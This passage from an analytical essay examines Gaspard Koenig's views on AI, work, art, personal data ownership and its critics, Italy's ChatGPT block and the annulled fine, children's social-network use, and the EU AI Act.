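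Koenig could stretch "correlating" to cover search and trial and error, but the word would then no longer describe a limit on what machines can do. The French writer and senior civil servant Raphaël Doan (2026) questions a similar view in *Et l'IA créa*, the common belief that AI is only "frozen knowledge", because new models can solve mathematical puzzles and write poems.

The same view of AI shaped how Koenig expected it to change science. The IRDT review summarises his prediction as a science without causality, in which correlations make theory unnecessary. Koenig describes software of this kind from VoxelCloud, a medical imaging company, which relates symptoms to scans without addressing causes. The prediction does not fit computer-checked proofs, which give a reason for every step. But his argument about ends still holds, because a machine can find a good move or a proof without caring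 about either.

### Chess, running and jobs

Koenig is just as calm about work. He told Napreenko that machines have long beaten people at chess, yet the game is more popular than ever. People also still run races, though a car can accelerate to 100 kilometres an hour. He therefore cares little what machines can do. He expects only jobs that are "already automated" to disappear, by which he seems to mean work that people already do mechanically.

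He equates these jobs with what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", which are so pointless that even the people who do them cannot justify them. But mechanical work is not necessarily pointless. A call-centre worker who reads from a script may solve a customer's problem, while a consultant may write varied and inventive reports that nobody needs. AI could easily replace the call-centre worker and leave the consultant in place.

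The sporting examples show that an activity can survive when machines do it better, but they are weaker evidence that anyone will pay for it. Hardly anyone hires a runner to carry a letter, though people still run for pleasure. Chess players enjoy the game, and spectators want to watch people, whereas an employer usually wants the result.

In the book, Koenig had paid more attention to working conditions. He met Siddharth Suri, a Microsoft researcher who studies the people who label data and do other small online tasks through Amazon's platform, also named Mechanical Turk. Suri found that whenever AI solves one problem, another appears that needs human help. This supports Koenig's belief that automation keeps creating work, though he reports that this work pays an average of two dollars an hour.

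In the interview, Koenig gave no figures for his claim that only mechanical jobs will disappear, and other kinds of work could shrink too. Many office jobs mix routine tasks with ones that need judgement. If software takes over the routine half, an employer may need five people instead of ten, even though none of the ten had a purely mechanical job.

Such an employer can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone, by not hiring until enough people have left. Koenig's prediction about which jobs will disappear overlooks this kind of loss, in which a young person never gets a first job.

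### Art and writing

Koenig applied the chess comparison to jobs, but it suits art better because audiences often care who made a work. Someone who admires a singer may not want a perfect imitation, just as a chess fan may prefer watching a grandmaster to watching a stronger computer.

Chess spectators, however, know whether they are watching a person or a machine, but a listener may need a label to tell. The comparison therefore depends on people knowing where a work came from, and Koenig fears they are losing that kind of knowledge.

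He was gloomier about art in 2019. A chapter of his book is about "art without artists", and the IRDT reviewer says he feared an art without any creative activity. AI's drawings did not impress him then. The Google engineer Blaise Agüera y Arcas had made a program condense millions of cat photographs into a single image. Koenig saw a confused patchwork of whiskers and something like a tail, which he took as proof that the methods were crude. By April 2023 he was complaining that AI pictures looked too real.

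Koenig has no known column on writing, art or study from after April 2023, so it is unclear whether he still fears an art without artists. Others in France have taken up the subject, including Attali (2023), whose *Chat GPT 25* appeared in *Les Echos* within weeks of Koenig's column. Attali predicted that people would soon be able to delegate even the most creative activities to AI, perhaps at the risk of endangering humanity.

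The writer Bertrand Leclair's *Ce qu'écrire veut dire (au temps de l'IA)* (2026) is closer in spirit to the chess comparison. It discusses a contest between an AI and the Goncourt-winning novelist Hervé Le Tellier, staged by the magazine *Le Nouvel Obs*, which likened it to Kasparov's match against Deep Blue. Le Tellier found the machine's text astonishing. Leclair thinks people fear the wrong thing, because AI threatens the publishing industry, with its fixation on stories, but not the need for literature. Even if he is right, novelists could still lose their publishers.

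## What he wants governments and individuals to do

Koenig bases his remedies on a claim he made to Napreenko, that technology is neutral and people decide what to do with it. He was arguing against two opposite camps. He said that Jacques Ellul, a twentieth-century French critic of technology, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both think technology carries its own political ideology. Koenig cites *The Dawn of Everything*, in which Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow describe how some early communities responded to the first farming tools by settling down, while others stayed nomadic. His modern example is human cloning, which a broad consensus rejects.

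Napreenko objected that the history of AI is full of ideologically loaded design choices, as the researcher Matteo Pasquinelli has shown, and that these choices favour some uses over others. Koenig replied that the ideology lies in particular commercial uses. In the 1990s people dreamt of an open, libertarian internet, and then advertising and targeting took over. He uses AI to identify plants from their leaves, and doesn't feel that his phone is pushing him towards any particular view of society.

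This does not answer the objection, because a design can favour some uses before anyone sells it. In his own case against ChatGPT, Koenig blames its untraceable answers on how the software is built ("par construction"). It would still produce them if a charity gave it away without advertising. But his programme needs only the weaker claim that societies can refuse a technology or set conditions for it, which the cloning example supports.

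### A market in personal data

Koenig's oldest remedy is to let people own their personal data. In January 2018, *Les Echos* published his column on the subject and GenerationLibre published *My data are mine* (Léger, Landreau and colleagues, 2018). In his introduction to the report, Koenig compares personal data to a common pasture that companies graze without restraint. The state could take over the pasture, but he thinks this would give it far too much power. It could impose duties on the companies, as European data protection law does. Or it could give each person a plot, which he prefers and regards as a foundation for imposing those duties.

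In an article for Project Syndicate the same year, Koenig followed the categories of Roman law in proposing that people who own their data could use, destroy or sell them. People who wanted privacy would pay for online services with money instead of data. He likes the example of Waze, a navigation app. He would pay for it and keep his location private, while a lorry driver, whose constant journeys are worth more to the company, could ask for payment. Intermediaries would negotiate for millions of people at once, much as collecting societies do for musicians.

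He also saw ownership as a defence of free will against Harari's prediction, and wrote that it would strengthen "the very notion of individuality". A year later he included it in the remedy his book proposed.

The think tank is still campaigning for the idea, now as a remedy for data leaks. According to Génération Libre (2026), organisations report 24 leaks a day to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and the fines go to the state instead of the victims. People who owned their data could claim compensation directly.

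### The case against owning data

Pierre Bellanger, the founder of the radio station Skyrock, defended a similar idea in a 2014 book but later changed his mind. In *Données personnelles* (2018), his published debate with Koenig, he argues that personal data are more like a ball of wool than a bag of marbles, because pulling on one end unravels the rest. An address book belongs to one person but contains the details of many others. Koenig replies that technology will separate each person's share of the data. With facial recognition, for instance, each person in a group photograph could choose whether to be identifiable.

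That might work for photographs, but Bellanger has a harder case. Researchers compare volunteers' supermarket receipts with their medical records and find that a certain way of shopping goes with colon cancer. An insurer can now use this finding to charge more to someone who took no part in the study. Under Koenig's system she could refuse to show the insurer her receipts, but if everyone with a healthy shopping basket shows theirs, the insurer can infer that hers is unhealthy. Owning her data doesn't protect her from what other people's data reveal. The researchers Casilli and Tubaro likewise consider personal data thoroughly collective, and want regulators to protect the people who produce data rather than property rights in it.

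Laurent Solly, Facebook's director for France and southern Europe, raised different objections to Koenig in *Kœnig-Solly*, by Durand-Parenti, Grallet and Parrino (2018). Solly doubted that raw data are worth much before a company turns them into a service. Koenig answered that nobody sells a single grain of wheat, yet a tonne has a price. The comparison shows that data have some value, but a Facebook user, unlike a farmer, has only a small amount to sell.

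When Solly also asked about inequality, Koenig replied that the value of data has little to do with income, as the lorry driver shows. That addresses who gets paid, but not who can afford to refuse. He took up that point in the debate with Bellanger and referred to another of his proposals, a universal income. If data property needs a universal income to be fair, it is a much larger reform than it first appears.

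A third group of critics thinks that personal data should not be for sale. The head of the CNIL told Koenig that people would end up selling their kidneys. Koenig pointed out that companies already make money from personal data, but accepted that some rights should not be sold. He cited John Stuart Mill, who held that people cannot sell themselves into slavery, and agreed that nobody can sell the power to consent.

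The most serious difficulty may be practical. Bellanger expected that each resale for a new purpose would require new consent, and that people would just click "OK", as they already do. Koenig complains that the average American would need 76 days a year to read all the terms and conditions they accept. He would leave the work to "smart contracts", programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. This fits his advice to decide in advance which influences to allow, but only if people set the terms with care instead of accepting the defaults.

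CNIL's *Monetisation of personal data* (2025) mentions several real schemes for selling one's data, including one from Dataprev, a Brazilian public company. These schemes make a market look feasible, but the objections about refusal and other people's data apply to a working market too.

### What it would change for a language model

Koenig mentions data property only in passing in the April 2023 column and does not explain what it would mean for ChatGPT. The most direct effect would be that developers would need permission to train on texts containing personal data, and the data's owners could ask for money. The payments might be small. If a developer set aside a billion euros a year for 500 million people (invented figures), each would receive two euros. Much of the training text would be unaffected, because a work like Rousseau's *Emile* is not personal data, and living authors would rely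 on copyright.

The right to destroy one's data would be harder to apply. A company can delete a customer's file, but once a model has been trained on a text, the text's effects are spread across the model's parameters. The owner could demand that the next model be trained without the text, but that would do little about the model already in use.

None of this would make ChatGPT's answers true. It would still have invented the Rousseau quotation even if OpenAI had paid everyone whose data it used. Data ownership could even make some answers worse. If Koenig withheld his own data, a model would have less information about him, and its answer to a question about who he was might be even less accurate, unless it declined to answer.

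Payment also raises a problem that Koenig doesn't mention. In 2018 he expected technology to trace the value each person produces. For a language model, that would mean finding out which training texts contributed to which answers, and in 2023 he said that nobody can do this. A flat fee for inclusion in the training data would avoid the problem, but would not pay people according to what they contribute. If engineers learned to trace contributions reliably, they would also largely solve the problem of missing sources.

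### Italy's block and the fine that followed

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of users in Italy. La Voce di New York (2023) reported that OpenAI had not told people about its use of their data, and that the authority saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train the software. ChatGPT had also suffered a data breach on 20 March. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial Intelligence, Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ChatGPT* (2023) also mentions the lack of age checks.

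Koenig found these grounds too modest. He could not see how anyone could condemn ChatGPT on them without unplugging the whole internet, since most platforms exploit personal data just as much. He has a point about the wider digital economy, but he passes over another of the authority's objections. According to VelvetMag (2023), the authority said that ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, and that it therefore processed personal data inaccurately. Koenig made much the same complaint about the biography ChatGPT wrote of him. But European data protection law covers only living people, so the Italian case was indeed too modest to address another of his worries, a false quotation from Rousseau.

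OpenAI responded to the order by cutting off access to ChatGPT in Italy and said it was ready to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order did not require anyone to shut down the internet. The Italian authority gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet conditions on information, people's rights and the legal basis for using their data, and ChatGPT returned at the end of that month.

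In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction. The case had belonged in Ireland since February 2024, when the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment in the EU. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, and the law firm presumes that the Irish regulator will take up the question. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the annulled fine as the only one in Europe.

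### Competition and anonymous payment

When Napreenko suggested that restricting technology would make Europe less competitive, Koenig answered that his proposals would reduce efficiency, not competition. He argued that competition makes firms more efficient in an industrial economy but less efficient in AI, where a monopoly that pools everyone's data can learn more than several rivals that each hold a share. He accepts the loss of efficiency because he regards competition as part of personal freedom.

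He may be conceding too much. Extra data usually bring diminishing returns, and rivals also have a reason to find better methods. Competition could even help with truthfulness, because the leading models differ greatly in how often they guess when they do not know a fact. Users who can switch can choose a more cautious model, if they care about caution and can find out which models are cautious.

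Koenig also wants people to be able to pay without leaving a trail. He supported the Austrian chancellor's proposal to protect cash in the constitution, and told Napreenko that the same technology could serve either anonymous electronic payment or "terrifying" state digital currencies. This fits awkwardly with his market in data. *My data are mine* proposes ways to authenticate users so they can sell their data, and in the debate with Bellanger he recommended the market to the French finance ministry because it could charge VAT on the sales. People who sell their data would therefore have to identify themselves to somebody.

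### Children and social networks

Koenig told Napreenko that he had proposed a bill to ban social networks for people under 16, adding that parents should in any case decide until a child is 15. His reason is what he calls cognitive inequality. He argues that Steve Jobs kept his own children away from the iPad and educated parents make theirs read and exercise, while working-class children have smartphones from the age of two and "literally become less intelligent as a result". He cites China's limits on children's time on TikTok as an example to follow, although he usually treats the country as a warning.

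He offers no evidence for the claim about intelligence. Supporting it would take studies that separate the effect of phones from other differences between rich and poor families. He also says, without qualification, that everyone is happy with the existing ban on phones in French middle schools and that no one suffers from it.

Koenig had told Bellanger's audience that he was flatly opposed to protecting individuals from themselves, but liberals have long made an exception for children. Mill, for example, limited his principle of liberty to adults. The ban is harder to reconcile with anonymity, because a website can keep out under-16s only by checking age, and many such checks require adults to prove theirs as well.

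### Keeping the phone off

Koenig's advice to individuals is a kind of updated Stoicism. He takes it from Montaigne, who used discipline to resist the craving for news that makes people break off a conversation to open a letter. Koenig has turned off all notifications on his phone, and he switches it off while he writes in the morning. He does not use geolocation, so before going somewhere new he studies the route on Google Maps and tries to memorise it. He also suggests anonymising searches so that earlier ones do not shape the results.

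These habits are free and suit the danger he described in 2019. Someone who memorises a route still relies on Google's map, but has to look at the alternatives and can change course on the way. The habits do much less about false answers, since turning off notifications doesn't protect a reader from an invented quotation. Going back to the original text, as he did with Rousseau, would help.

### A call for intervention, and the AI Act

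At the end of the April 2023 column, Koenig asks whether governments should intervene against the threat to truth and answers, "Evidemment, et vite" ("Obviously, and fast"), but he names no measure. He complains that governments still think in terms of productivity gains and are less able than ever to coordinate worldwide, which reminds him of the deadlock over ecology. By October he was more hopeful about Europe, where he found the prospects for deciding such matters publicly "encouraging".

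The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and Koenig is not known to have commented on it. The law shows that a large market can act without waiting for a world agreement. It also binds foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU, as Ho-Dac (2024) explains in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and under the original timetable its provisions were to start applying in stages between February 2025 and August 2027.

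The Act's labelling rules come closest to addressing his worry about Midjourney's realistic pictures. As adopted, they require providers to mark synthetic text, images and sound in a machine-detectable form, and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Labels can help viewers recognise an AI-generated picture, but they do little for someone who asks ChatGPT for a quotation, because that person already knows the answer comes from AI and needs to know whether Rousseau wrote the words.

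The Act also bans some forms of manipulation, but the ban is probably too narrow to address Koenig's fears for free will. It covers only techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The flood of suggestions from his projector would hardly qualify, nor would a navigation app that sends a driver the long way round. Ho-Dac observes that all the Act's prohibitions have conditions and many have exceptions. One is a broad exception for police use of biometric systems. This bears on another of Koenig's concerns, as he saw France's approval of smart cameras for the Olympic Games as a crack in Europe's resistance.

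Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, late in the negotiations because generative AI had spread so quickly. The most powerful models face stricter duties, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. All providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, with some allowance for trade secrets. Readers can learn from this summary what kinds of text a model was trained on, but not which texts a particular answer draws on.
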